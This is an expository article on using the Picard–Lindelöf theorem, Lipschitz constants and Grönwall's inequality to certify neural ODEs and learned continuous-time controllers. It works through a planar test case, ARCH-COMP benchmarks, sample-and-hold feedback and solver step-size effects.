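# Lipschitz bounds for neural ODEs and learned continuous-time controllers: what the Picard–Lindelöf theorem lets an auditor certify

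## The theorem and the learned systems it applies to

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem is the basic existence and uniqueness result for ordinary differential equations, which describe a system by its rate of change. It gives conditions under which such an equation has exactly one solution with a given starting state, and a length of time for which that solution is guaranteed to exist. Ernst Lindelöf published his version in 1894, generalising an earlier method of Émile Picard. The result is also called the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem.

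For most of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem's history, people applied it to equations they had derived from physics, chemistry or epidemiology. Engineers now also train neural networks to supply the equation. The resulting formula has thousands or millions of coefficients, so nobody can read the equation's properties off it. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to vouch for the system before it runs, must therefore check the theorem's conditions by computation and know exactly what they guarantee.

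### From derived equations to learned ones

An ordinary differential equation with a starting state has the form

x'(t) = f(t, x(t)), x(0) = x₀.

Here x(t) is the state at time t, a list of n numbers, and f is the vector field, the function that gives the state's rate of change at each time and state. A solution, or trajectory, is a curve that starts at x₀ and whose slope equals f at every moment. *On Neural Differential Equations* (Kidger, 2021) uses the example of the SIR model of an epidemic, whose state consists of the susceptible, infected and removed shares of a population. Susceptible people become infected at a rate proportional to the product of the susceptible and infected shares, and infected people are removed at a rate proportional to the infected share. Theory determines the form of f, leaving only two parameters to be estimated from data.

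A neural ODE keeps the equation and replaces f with a neural network. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) proposed this as a new family of deep models. An ordinary deep network passes its hidden state through a fixed sequence of layers. In a neural ODE, the network gives the derivative of the hidden state, and a numerical solver computes the output. Neural ODEs are closely related to residual networks, a common architecture that updates its state by adding a correction at each layer. Kidger points out that this update is Euler's method, the simplest solver, applied to a neural ODE. The idea is older than the name, and Kidger's thesis lists work from the 1990s, including a network fitted to the dynamics of a chemical reaction in 1992. Kidger sees little to gain from neural ODEs in image classification and much more in physical modelling, where a network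 can fill in a term that theory lacks. In one ocean climate model, a small network supplies the turbulent vertical heat flux.

Controllers bring in a second ingredient, the physical system under control, which engineers call the plant. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) writes the plant as x' = f(x, u), where u is the control input, and lets a neural network with weights w produce u. An open-loop controller computes u from the time alone. A closed-loop controller computes it from the current state, and substituting it into the plant gives

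x' = f(x, u(x; w)),

a single differential equation with a network inside its vector field. A learned continuous-time controller, in what follows, is a network of this second kind, and "the closed loop" means the combined equation. The theorem applies to the combined equation. A well-behaved network attached to a badly behaved plant gets no help from it.

One example from robotics is *ODE Policy* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a network to give the rate of change of a robot's action. The action is the target that the robot's low-level controller tracks. The policy takes camera images and an instruction as input, holds them fixed for a short stretch, and integrates the action forward in physical time from where the previous stretch ended. It had the highest success rate on all 14 real-world tasks, which covered single-arm, dual-arm, dexterous and humanoid robots. Earlier robot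 policies built on differential equations fixed the form of the vector field or forced it to converge to a target, and some of them had stability guarantees as a result. Jia and colleagues impose no structural constraint because, in their view, such constraints confined each older system to a few motions. Their design therefore comes with no guarantee, and anyone who wants one has to derive it from the trained weights.

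### The Lipschitz constant

The property to extract is a limit on how abruptly the vector field changes from one state to the next. The Lipschitz constant L of f on a region is the smallest number for which

|f(t, x) − f(t, y)| ≤ L |x − y|

for every pair of states x, y in the region and every time t under consideration. The bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length; another way of measuring length gives another value of L. Since f is a velocity and x a position, L has the unit of one over time, which is why 1/L will turn up below as a duration. If one L serves for all states, f is globally Lipschitz. If every state merely has some neighbourhood with a finite L of its own, f is locally Lipschitz. The function x² is of the local kind, because its slope 2x grows without limit. The function tanh, a common choice for the nonlinear units of a network, is globally Lipschitz with L = 1.

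For a smooth f there is a direct route to L through the Jacobian Df, the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state. Hanche-Olsen (2007), in *Well-posedness for ODEs*, derives it by walking along the straight segment from x to y:

f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ Df(x + s(y − x)) (y − x) ds.

The operator norm ‖Df‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix Df can stretch a vector. If that norm is at most L along the segment, the integral has length at most L|y − x|. Two states a tiny distance apart in the direction that Df stretches most have velocities that differ by nearly ‖Df‖ times that distance, so L cannot be smaller than ‖Df‖ at any point. On a region that contains the segment between any two of its points, the smallest valid L is therefore the supremum of ‖Df‖.

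A small neural ODE will serve throughout as a test case. Its state is a point in the plane and its equation is x' = −2x + W tanh(x), with W = [[0, 1.5], [−1.5, 0]] and tanh acting on each coordinate separately. Written out,

x₁' = −2x₁ + 1.5 tanh(x₂), x₂' = −2x₂ − 1.5 tanh(x₁).

The term −2x pulls the state towards the origin, while W turns it around the origin. The Jacobian is −2I + W D, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the slopes of tanh, which lie between 0 and 1. The term −2I has norm 2 and W D has norm at most 1.5, so L ≤ 3.5. At the origin both slopes equal 1 and the Jacobian is [[−2, 1.5], [−1.5, −2]], which multiplies the length of every vector by √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5. So L lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and 3.5 is a certified bound for every state in the plane.

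### Statement and proof

Suppose that on the box of times |t| ≤ a and states |x − x₀| ≤ b, the function f is continuous, satisfies |f| ≤ M, and is Lipschitz in x with some finite constant L. Then the equation x' = f(t, x) with x(0) = x₀ has exactly one solution for |t| ≤ min(a, b/M).

A state that moves at speed M or less needs at least time b/M to cover the distance b, so until then it cannot leave the region where f has been checked. The existence time b/M does not depend on the size of the Lipschitz constant L, which only has to be finite.

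The proof begins by trading the differential equation for an integral equation. Integrating both sides shows that a continuous curve x(t) solves the problem exactly when

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, x(s)) ds.

The right-hand side, written (Px)(t), defines the Picard operator P, which takes a candidate trajectory x and integrates the velocities that f assigns along it to produce a new candidate. A solution is a fixed point of P, meaning a curve that P leaves unchanged. We consider all continuous curves on the interval from 0 to h, with h no greater than a, that stay within distance b of x₀. (The argument for negative times is the same with time reversed.) The distance between two curves x and y, written ‖x − y‖, is the largest gap between them at any time in the interval.

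P keeps curves inside this collection if h is short enough, because the new curve departs from x₀ by at most Mh, and Mh ≤ b when h ≤ b/M. P also pulls curves together. At any time t up to h,

|(Px)(t) − (Py)(t)| ≤ ∫₀ᵗ L |x(s) − y(s)| ds ≤ Lh ‖x − y‖.

If Lh < 1, each application of P multiplies the distance between any two curves by at most θ = Lh, so P is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, P then has exactly one fixed point. Applying P repeatedly to any curve in the collection produces a sequence of curves. The gaps between successive curves shrink at least as fast as 1, θ, θ², and so on, so their sum is finite and the curves converge to a limit. The limit is continuous, it stays within b of x₀, and P leaves it unchanged. It is the only fixed point because any two fixed points at distance d must satisfy d ≤ θd, which forces d = 0.

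The argument so far has compared only curves that stay within b of x₀, so it does not rule out another solution that leaves this ball. The University of Washington's *Ordinary Differential Equations* notes close this gap by showing that any solution stays in the ball at every time before b/M, because it starts at x₀ and moves at speed at most M while inside.

Two rounds by hand show the operator at work. Take the scalar equation x' = −2x with x(0) = 1, which is one coordinate of the test case with the coupling W removed. Here L = 2, and the true solution is e^(−2t). Begin with the constant curve p₀(t) = 1. Then

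p₁(t) = 1 − 2 ∫₀ᵗ 1 ds = 1 − 2t,

p₂(t) = 1 − 2 ∫₀ᵗ (1 − 2s) ds = 1 − 2t + 2t².

At t = 0.25 these give 0.5 and 0.625, compared with a true value of 0.607. Each round adds the next term of the exponential series. Lecture notes from Radboud University bound the error of the k-th curve by θᵏ/(1 − θ) times the first gap ‖p₀ − p₁‖. With h = 0.25, the bound for p₂ is 0.25, while the actual error is 0.018. The bound is safe but far from tight, as is almost every quantity built from L. The same notes warn that Picard iteration, though useful in the proof, is a poor numerical method.

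### Why two existence times are in circulation

The proof used the condition h < 1/L, which is not in the theorem and can greatly shorten the guaranteed time. Consider x' = tanh(100x), a single steep unit, with b = 1. Its speed never reaches 1, so b/M exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees a solution up to at least time 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, so the contraction argument covers only times below 0.01, a hundredfold loss due entirely to the method of proof.

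The limit on h comes from measuring the distance between two curves by their largest gap. For the equation x' = Lx, P turns two constant curves one unit apart into curves whose gap grows as Lt and reaches Lh at the end of the interval. Once h passes 1/L, P no longer contracts by this measure, although the equation still has a solution. In the hand calculation for x' = −2x, the first two iterates at t = 1, twice the limit of 1/L = 0.5, are −1 and 1, which looks like divergence. However, the tenth iterate is 0.1354, close to the true value of 0.1353.

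The University of Washington notes explain why the iterates converge on the whole interval up to min(a, b/M) by bounding the gap between successive iterates at each time t separately. If M₀ is the greatest speed that f assigns to the starting state x₀, the gap at time t is at most M₀ Lᵏ tᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!. The factorial eventually grows faster than any power of Lt, so the iterates converge.

A second remedy keeps the contraction argument and changes the ruler. Measure the distance between two curves by the largest value of e^(−λt)|x(t) − y(t)|, so that late gaps count for less than early ones. Repeating the estimate above with this weight gives a contraction factor of

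(L/λ)(1 − e^(−λh)).

The Radboud University notes set λ = 2L, which makes the factor less than one half for any interval length h. Setting λ = L makes it 1 − e^(−Lh), which is also always below 1. *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* (2026) has a factor of the same form, 1 − e^(−A(T)) over a horizon T. The equation of its neural ODE holds only at almost every time, and the standard theorem does not directly apply to it.

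The third way round is continuation, which means solving up to time 1/(2L), taking the end point as a new starting state, and solving again. Each piece uses up some of the room b, at a rate of at most M, so together the pieces cover a time of b/M. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. One lemma gives a solution for a time limited by the scale of the weights and the Lipschitz constant of the activation function. The next repeats the step to reach any chosen horizon T, which is possible because the vector field is globally Lipschitz and so the steps never have to get shorter.

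An auditor will find both numbers in print. Hanche-Olsen requires both h ≤ b/M and h < 1/L, and Varolin's (2026) course notes, *A Primer on Ordinary Differential Equations*, require essentially the same. Both are correct, since each needs only to establish a solution for some positive time. A certificate that includes the extra condition h < 1/L is valid but gives up time unnecessarily. Even without that condition, a certificate must still establish that L is finite.

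### Weaker and stronger assumptions

If f is only assumed to be continuous, Peano's theorem still gives a solution for the same time min(a, b/M), but the solution may not be unique. The usual counterexample is x' = 2√|x| started at zero. The proof constructs a broken line by following the slope at the starting state for a short step, recalculating the slope, and repeating. Euler's method computes exactly these broken lines. As the steps shrink, some subsequence of the lines converges to a solution, but according to the University of Washington notes, the full sequence fails to converge in certain examples. Without a Lipschitz condition, then, a solver's results may not converge to one answer as its time step is refined.

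Suppose instead that f is Lipschitz in the state, with one constant L for all states and all times from 0 to T. The solution then has no ball to leave, so the weighted-norm argument works on the whole interval and gives exactly one solution from 0 to T. If the condition holds for every T, the solution exists for all time. Kidger states the theorem for neural ODEs in this global form and calls the matter straightforward, since a network is usually a composition of Lipschitz functions. That is fair for a network alone, but less safe for a closed loop, which also includes the plant, because physical models often contain products of state variables. Even the SIR model, which multiplies the susceptible and infected shares, is only locally Lipschitz on the whole space, and solutions of equations that are only locally Lipschitz may go to infinity in finite time.

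In its appendix, *Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026), a paper on inferring equations from data, states that a local Lipschitz condition is enough for a unique solution to exist on the interval from t₀ to t₀ + T. This is correct if T is short enough to satisfy the b/M condition, but the Picard–Lindelöf theorem does not guarantee that T can be as long as a mission.

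The test case passes the global test with L ≤ 3.5, so every starting state has exactly one trajectory, defined for all time. The University of Washington notes also give a bound on the trajectory's distance from its start at time t, which is at most (M₀/L)(e^(Lt) − 1), where M₀ is the initial speed and any certified upper bound can replace L. From the state (1, 0), the initial speed is about 2.3, so with L = 3.5 the bound after one unit of time is about 21. The trajectory actually stays within 2 of its start, because the pull towards the origin has strength 2|x| and the coupling can push back with at most 1.5|x|, so the distance to the origin only falls. The formula doesn't account for this because L measures how strongly the velocity varies, not the direction in which it points.

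### Grönwall's inequality

Existence and uniqueness concern one starting state, but sensors never report the state exactly, so an auditor also needs to know what happens to nearby states. The auditor can use Grönwall's inequality: if a differentiable function u satisfies u'(t) ≤ K u(t) for all t ≥ 0, then u(t) ≤ u(0) e^(Kt). This holds because the derivative of e^(−Kt) u(t) is e^(−Kt)(u'(t) − K u(t)), which is never positive, so e^(−Kt) u(t) never exceeds its initial value u(0).

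Let x and y be two solutions of the same equation, and let u = |x − y|² be their squared distance. (The distance itself may fail to be differentiable where it reaches zero, and squaring avoids the trouble.) Then

u' = 2 (x − y) · (f(t, x) − f(t, y)) ≤ 2L |x − y|² = 2L u.

Grönwall's inequality with K = 2L, followed by a square root, gives

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ e^(Lt) |x(0) − y(0)|.

The distance between two solutions grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt) over time t. Two solutions that start at the same point therefore stay equal, which proves uniqueness again without the contraction argument. Applying the same bound in reverse time shows that the distance is always at least e^(−Lt) times its initial value, so two distinct trajectories of a Lipschitz equation never merge in finite time.

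With 3.5 as the bound on L, this inequality allows an error of 0.001 in the starting state of the test case to grow to 0.033 after one unit of time and to 1.1 after two. No better bound follows from L alone, because the equation x' = Lx attains the factor e^(Lt) exactly. Solutions of x' = −Lx converge, even though that equation has the same Lipschitz constant. The differential form of the inequality also holds for negative K, so an auditor who can show that u' ≤ K u for some K below zero can conclude that trajectories converge.

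A variant covers errors in the model. Suppose the learned field differs from the true one by at most ε along the true trajectory, and both equations start from the same state. The gap between their solutions then grows at a rate of at most L times the gap plus ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the learned field, and the same argument bounds the gap by (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1). The bound uses the constant of the learned field, whose weights an auditor can inspect. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) also uses this constant as the stability constant in its estimates of trajectory error. The paper suggests steering it towards the true field's constant during training, rather than applying an arbitrary penalty. Because ε must bound the error at every point along the true trajectory, a small average velocity error on the training data is not enough to establish it.

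Hanche-Olsen calls a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data. Before a system is switched on, an auditor needs to know whether a solution exists for the whole mission, not just for the first b/M seconds, and whether it is unique for the network and plant as built. The auditor also needs to know how far a small error in the starting state can move the system from its intended path by the time it matters.

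## Fixing the equation that the certificate will cover

Before computing any Lipschitz constant, an auditor has to write down the equation that the deployed system follows. Besides the network, this equation has to include the plant and the timing of the control updates for a controller, or the numerical solver for a neural ODE.

### The closed-loop bound

Let the plant be x' = g(x, u) and the controller u = p(x), so that the closed loop is x' = g(x, p(x)). Write L_gx for the Lipschitz constant of g in the state with the input fixed, L_gu for its constant in the input with the state fixed, and L_p for the constant of the controller. To compare two states x and y, change one argument of g at a time:

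|g(x, p(x)) − g(y, p(y))| ≤ |g(x, p(x)) − g(y, p(x))| + |g(y, p(x)) − g(y, p(y))|

≤ L_gx |x − y| + L_gu |p(x) − p(y)|

≤ (L_gx + L_gu L_p) |x − y|.

The Lipschitz constant of the closed loop is therefore at most L_gx + L_gu L_p.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, supplies real plants to try this on. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an inverted pendulum that a network controls through a torque T. With their parameters the equations are

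x₁' = x₂, x₂' = 2 sin(x₁) + 8T,

where x₁ is the angle from the upright position and x₂ the angular velocity. Here L_gx = 2 and L_gu = 8, so the bound is 2 + 8L_p. A network with a modest constant of 1 takes the closed loop from 2 to 10, because the plant multiplies every change in torque by eight.

The function p also includes whatever happens between the network and the actuator. In another ARCH-COMP benchmark, a cart with a rotating weight, the user must multiply the network's output by 11 for two of the controllers, which makes L_p eleven times the Lipschitz constant of the network in the file. A third controller subtracts 10 from the output instead, which leaves L_p unchanged.

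The sum can overstate the true constant because it ignores cancellation. For the plant x' = x + u with u = −3x, the formula gives 1 + 3 = 4, but the closed loop is x' = −2x, which has constant 2. An auditor who can differentiate both parts can get a tighter bound by bounding the norm of the combined Jacobian, ∂g/∂x + (∂g/∂u)Dp.

Like the SIR model, many plants have no finite Lipschitz constant over all states. A polynomial plant of degree two or more is in general Lipschitz only on bounded regions. For example, the equations for a rotating rigid body in the same competition contain the term −1.5ω₁ω₃, a product of two angular velocities. Its slope in ω₁ is −1.5ω₃, which stays within 1.5 only where |ω₃| ≤ 1. A car model also has no global Lipschitz constant because it includes air drag, 0.0001v², but at speeds v up to 40 the drag adds at most 0.008 to the slope. The quadrotor benchmark needs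 a tighter restriction because its equations contain the tangent of the pitch angle, which is undefined at 90 degrees.

The formula still holds on a bounded region if the constants hold for every state in the region paired with every input the controller can produce there. All these pairs must be covered because the derivation evaluates g at (y, p(x)), which pairs the state y with the input the controller produces at another state x.

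The plant may itself be a learned model. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) presents a verifier that treats a neural ODE controlled by a second network as a separate class from a neural ODE alone. The formula also covers that case, with L_gx and L_gu as the constants of the plant network.

### Continuous feedback and sample-and-hold

The equation x' = g(x, p(x)) assumes that the controller responds to the state at every instant. Digital controllers usually read the state at intervals and keep their output constant in between. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) writes this sample-and-hold arrangement as

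x'(t) = g(x(t), p(x(iδ))) for iδ ≤ t ≤ (i + 1)δ,

where δ is the sampling period and i counts the samples.

Within one period the input is constant, so the theorem requires only that the plant be Lipschitz in the state. If the solution lasts the whole period, it ends at exactly one state, from which the controller computes exactly one new input, and the argument repeats. This argument does not use the controller's Lipschitz constant L_p. For example, the aircraft collision-avoidance system in one ARCH-COMP benchmark scores nine possible instructions to the pilot each second and issues the one with the highest score. Its output jumps when a different instruction scores highest, but once the pilot's response is fixed, there is exactly one trajectory from each starting state.

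A loop with unique solutions can still fail to be well-posed, because its solutions may not depend continuously on the starting state. An example is the plant x' = u with a sampling period of 0.1 and a controller that outputs −1 when x ≥ 0 and +1 when x < 0. A start at 0.001 leads to −0.099 after one period, and a start at −0.001 leads to 0.099. The gap grows from 0.002 to 0.198, and moving the starts closer together on either side of zero does not shrink it below 0.198.

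A Lipschitz controller restores continuous dependence. Over one period, Grönwall's inequality bounds the growth of a gap by the factor

e^(L_gx δ) + (L_gu L_p / L_gx)(e^(L_gx δ) − 1).

For the pendulum with L_p = 1 and δ = 0.05, the factor is 1.53, compared with 1.65 under continuous feedback. But the hardware can undo this. *Verse* (2026), which describes a verification tool for multi-agent systems, notes that an actuator that rounds its commands to fixed levels introduces a discontinuity, while proportional feedback does not.

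Sampling also changes what counts as the state. Two sampled trajectories can pass through the same plant state with different held inputs and then separate, so the plant state alone no longer determines the future. The auditor has to add the held input and the time since the last sample. Sampling need not be periodic. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025), the state triggers the next sample to save communication, so the triggering rule is part of the system.

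Treating fast sampling as continuous feedback can introduce large errors. *From open-loop representations to closed-loop feedback implementations in differential games* (2026) tested this with a neural feedback law for a two-player game. Short sampling periods reproduced the continuous solution, but in other runs the sampled solution deviated greatly from it on surfaces where the best action changes abruptly.

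For the pendulum, the two readings lead to opposite verdicts. The starting angle lies between 1 and 1.175 and the starting angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. The specification requires the angle to stay between 0 and 1 from time 0.5 to time 1, and the controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. Three tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, computed enclosures (sets that provably contain every reachable state) for the sampled system and verified the specification. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback. With the same network, plant and specification, it found a violation in a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set, where the angle had not fallen below 1 by time 0.5.

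These results do not conflict, because they concern different equations. Perhaps unexpectedly, the sampled system is the safe one here. A plausible cause is that the held torque lags behind the angle. As the pendulum begins to swing back, the torque is still the stronger one computed for a larger angle, so the pendulum reaches the target range a little sooner. Sasaki and colleagues also list the rigid-body benchmark as affected, but their text reports success for immrax while their table shows a violation, so the pendulum is the clearer case.

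### The solver as part of the model

A physical plant moves in continuous time by itself. A neural ODE in software moves only as its solver computes. Euler's method with step h replaces the equation by the map

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h f(xₖ),

which returns exactly one next state whether or not the equation has a solution. For example, x' = x² with x(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1. Ten Euler steps of 0.1 give 6.13 at that time. A finite output from the solver is therefore no evidence that a solution exists.

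Implicit solvers, by contrast, must solve an equation for the next state. One such scheme averages f along the straight line from the current state to the next one. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* shows that its step has a unique result if hM < 2, where M is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of f. The contraction argument applies again, because moving the end of the line by d moves its points by d/2 on average, so the iteration for the next state contracts by the factor hM/2.

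To bound Euler's error, suppose that the acceleration |x''| is at most A along the true solution. A step from an exact state then misses by at most Ah²/2, and each later step multiplies the accumulated error by at most 1 + hL. Adding up the contributions gives

|x(tₖ) − xₖ| ≤ (Ah/2L)(e^(L tₖ) − 1).

In the test case x' = −2x + W tanh(x), started at (1, 0), the distance to the origin never exceeds 1. With L = 3.5, the speed is at most 3.5, and the acceleration, Df(x) f(x), is at most 12.25. For a step size of h = 0.1, the error bound at t = 1 is 5.6, while the actual error is about 0.04. An auditor who relied on this bound alone would need about 5,600 steps to certify an error of 0.01.

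A separate condition, hL < 1, guarantees that Euler's method keeps distinct trajectories apart, as a Lipschitz equation does. After one step, two states x and y are still at least (1 − hL)|x − y| apart, so they cannot merge. If f is globally Lipschitz, every state z also has a predecessor, which is the fixed point of the contraction x ↦ z − h f(x), and the step is therefore invertible. In the test case, the condition holds for any h below 0.286. For x' = −2x, hL reaches 1 at h = 0.5, and Euler's method then sends every state to zero in one step. At h = 0.75 the step is invertible again, but the state changes sign each time, which no true solution does.

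Ehrhardt, Gottschalk and Riedlinger (2025), in *Numerical and Statistical Analysis of NeuralODE with Runge-Kutta Time Integration*, prove a similar result for a second-order solver, showing that its map remains a differentiable bijection if the step is small enough. They need this for generative models, which compute probability densities by a change of variables that fails if two inputs share an output.

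### Models that fit only their own step size

Training usually adjusts the network so that the solver's output matches the data, so the weights can come to depend on the solver's error. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on classification tasks in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, published as *ResNet After All*. They trained models with various step sizes, then tested each with finer steps and more accurate solvers. Models trained with coarse steps lost accuracy sharply when the solver improved, and their computed trajectories crossed. Below a critical training step size, the choice of test solver stopped mattering. The change came between 9 and 16 network evaluations per input for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and between 65 and 129 for a synthetic task with concentric rings.

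Classification accuracy can miss large trajectory errors, because an inaccurate trajectory can still end in the right class. *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics* (Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues, 2022) instead measured trajectory error as trained models were evaluated at smaller and smaller steps. Models trained with Euler's method were accurate only near the step size used in training. For models trained with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver, the error levelled off at a small value on all four physical systems tested.

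Their simplest example is a frictionless oscillator sampled every 0.1 time units. The exact motion over one interval is a rotation R through 0.1 radians. A linear model that fits the data perfectly with one Euler step per interval must satisfy I + 0.1θ = R, so its learned matrix is θ = (R − I)/0.1. The diagonal entries of θ are about −0.05, although the true ones are zero. An accurate solution of the learned equation therefore decays like e^(−0.05t), falling to 37% of its initial amplitude after 20 time units. The same model keeps a constant amplitude when run with the Euler step used in training. An auditor who analysed only the vector field could correctly prove that its trajectories converge, but the model deployed with that Euler step would not have that property.

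*An Error Analysis Framework for Neural Network Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2021) points out that such errors do no harm if the model always runs at the step size used in training. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that implausibly high accuracy can be a warning sign. On pendulum data, its Euler-trained model was much more accurate than a genuine Euler discretisation could be. The more recent *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* found that models trained on trajectories still overfit both the solver and the step size, while models trained on velocities, using its own method, worked with other solvers and step sizes. Gao and colleagues found that the solver had little effect on training, but they tested a simple system and warn that the result may not hold for harder ones.

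Many neural ODEs use adaptive solvers. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) describes how such a solver estimates its own error and shortens or lengthens its steps to meet a tolerance the user sets. The number of steps then depends on the input, which complicates any proof about the computed output. *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* restricts the solver to a discrete set of step sizes, so that a graph can represent its possible paths and an analysis can cover them.

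### From a neural ODE to a residual network

A residual block computes u + f(u), which is one Euler step of length 1. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, bound the difference between this output and the neural ODE's state at t = 1, so that a safety proof for one model can also cover the other. By Taylor's theorem, the difference is ½Df(x) f(x), half the acceleration, where x is the state at some intermediate time. The method computes a set containing every state the neural ODE visits between times 0 and 1, bounds this expression over that set, and adds the resulting set of errors to the reachable set of the model already analysed. If the enlarged set is safe, so is the other model.

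The paper writes the error using a single intermediate time. This is valid for one coordinate but not in general for a vector, whose coordinates may need different times. The numerical result still holds because the paper encloses the errors in a box, coordinate by coordinate.

On a five-dimensional neural ODE of the same form as the test case, the largest error in any coordinate was at most 0.064. An earlier bound multiplies this figure by (e^L − 1)/L, which for L = 3.62 gives 0.64, too wide to prove the safety property that the new bound established. The method saves less work than it appears to when the goal is to certify the neural ODE, because it starts by enclosing that model's trajectories. It is more useful for carrying a proof about the neural ODE over to the residual network that actually runs.

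The two models can give very different results. One step of length 1 takes the test case from (1, 0) to (−1, −1.14), further from the origin than it started, while the true solution reaches about (0.02, −0.13).

### What to record

Sasaki and colleagues suggest a single machine-readable file for each benchmark that would state the control period, the specification and how the controller connects to the plant. An auditor can keep the same kind of record, and its entry for inputs should include disturbances and how they may vary. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, the acceleration has a bounded error. JuliaReach models this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

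| Item | Test case, as solved above | ARCH-COMP pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| State | Point in the plane | Angle, angular velocity, held torque, time since last sample |
| Region | Whole plane; start at (1, 0) | All angles and velocities; start with angle 1 to 1.175, velocity 0 to 0.2 |
| Inputs | None | Torque from the network; no disturbance |
| Time span | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 second |
| Sampling period | None | 0.05 seconds, torque held |
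| Solver and step | Euler, h = 0.1 | None: the plant moves in continuous time |

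## Checking whether the network meets the Lipschitz condition

Once the equation is written down, an auditor can check the Lipschitz condition one component at a time. If p and q have Lipschitz constants L_p and L_q, their composition has a constant of at most L_p L_q, and their sum has one of at most L_p + L_q. A vector field built from Lipschitz parts by composition and addition is therefore Lipschitz, so the auditor only needs to look for parts that aren't. Some components are Lipschitz for all inputs, and some only on bounded regions. Others are discontinuous, or continuous but infinitely steep, at certain points. These points cause problems only if a trajectory can reach them.

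### Components that are Lipschitz everywhere

An affine layer, which maps x to Ax + b, has the constant ‖A‖. For a scalar activation function the constant is the steepest slope. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derived the values for the common activations and checked them numerically:

| Function | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| ReLU, max(0, x) | 1 |
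| tanh | 1 |
| Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| Softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1 | 1/2 |
| Swish | about 1.1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |

Earlier papers gave a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid and for softmax. This bound is valid but loose, and over ten sigmoid layers it inflates the product by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. It is more dangerous to assume that no activation has a Lipschitz constant above 1, because for ten GELU layers this makes the product 3.4 times too small, and it is then no longer a certified bound.

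The Picard–Lindelöf theorem requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which ReLU has. It doesn't require the slope to exist at every point, so it is a common error to conclude that a ReLU network may have several trajectories from one start because ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. In the test case x' = −2x + W tanh(x), replacing tanh with ReLU leaves the bound L ≤ 3.5 unchanged, and every start still has exactly one trajectory for all time.

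### What the kink does affect

The ReLU version of the test case reads

x₁' = −2x₁ + 1.5 relu(x₂), x₂' = −2x₂ − 1.5 relu(x₁).

On the trajectory from (0, −1), both ReLU terms are zero, so x₁ stays at zero and the trajectory runs along the kink of relu(x₁). Moving the start a small distance ε to the right lowers x₂ at time t by 1.5εt e^(−2t), while moving it to the left leaves x₂ unchanged. At t = 1, the sensitivity of x₂ to the starting value of x₁ is therefore −0.20 for moves to the right and 0 for moves to the left. The trajectory is unique and depends continuously on its start, but it has no derivative with respect to the start. This lack of a derivative occurs only on the negative halves of the two axes, which have no area. All other trajectories cross the kinks in an instant.

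Marx and Pauwels (2022), in *Path differentiability of ODE flows*, prove that such exceptions are rare for Lipschitz vector fields from a class that covers practically every formula a programmer would write, including ReLU networks. For almost every starting point, differentiating the equation formally gives the true derivative of the final state. Their example of an exception is x₁' = (1 − x₂)|x₁|, x₂' = 1, started at (0, 0). Every trajectory with x₂(0) = 0 returns to its original x₁ at time 2, so the true sensitivity is 1. But formal differentiation can assign |x₁| any slope from −1 to 1 at zero, at each moment, so it allows any answer between 1/e and e.

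This bears on training, which needs the gradient of the model's output. The adjoint method computes it by solving a second equation backwards in time. Gao and colleagues study the model h' = σ W φ(h)/√n, where φ is the activation, n the width and σ a scale factor. The backward equation for the gradient λ is

λ' = −σ diag(φ'(h)) Wᵀ λ/√n.

According to their abstract, both equations have unique solutions because the activations are smooth. Uniqueness doesn't require smoothness, and their proposition assumes only that φ is Lipschitz. The backward equation is linear in λ and has bounded coefficients. With ReLU, these coefficients jump in time whenever a hidden unit's input crosses zero, but the solution is still unique because the equation is linear and the coefficients stay bounded.

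A problem remains when a unit stays at zero, because φ'(0) is undefined. In this model, the input x = 0 keeps h at zero forever, which leaves every unit at its kink. With ReLU, the output is not differentiable there, so λ cannot be its gradient, although the proposition says it is for every input. This exception matters little in practice because the convergence theorem assumes inputs of length 1.

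Software sets φ'(0) by convention, usually to 0, and the sensitivities it computes can be wrong as a result. For example, x' = −x can be written as x' = −relu(x) + relu(−x). Starting from x = 0, the true sensitivity to the initial state after one unit of time is e⁻¹, about 0.37, but setting φ'(0) = 0 gives 1.

Smooth activation functions do help make gradients more accurate. Gao and colleagues prove that the error in the gradients of an Euler discretisation, compared with those of the neural ODE, shrinks in proportion to the step size if the activation function's derivative φ' is Lipschitz as well. ReLU doesn't meet that condition. In their experiments, networks with ReLU trained more slowly than networks with Softplus, and they think less accurate gradients are the likely reason.

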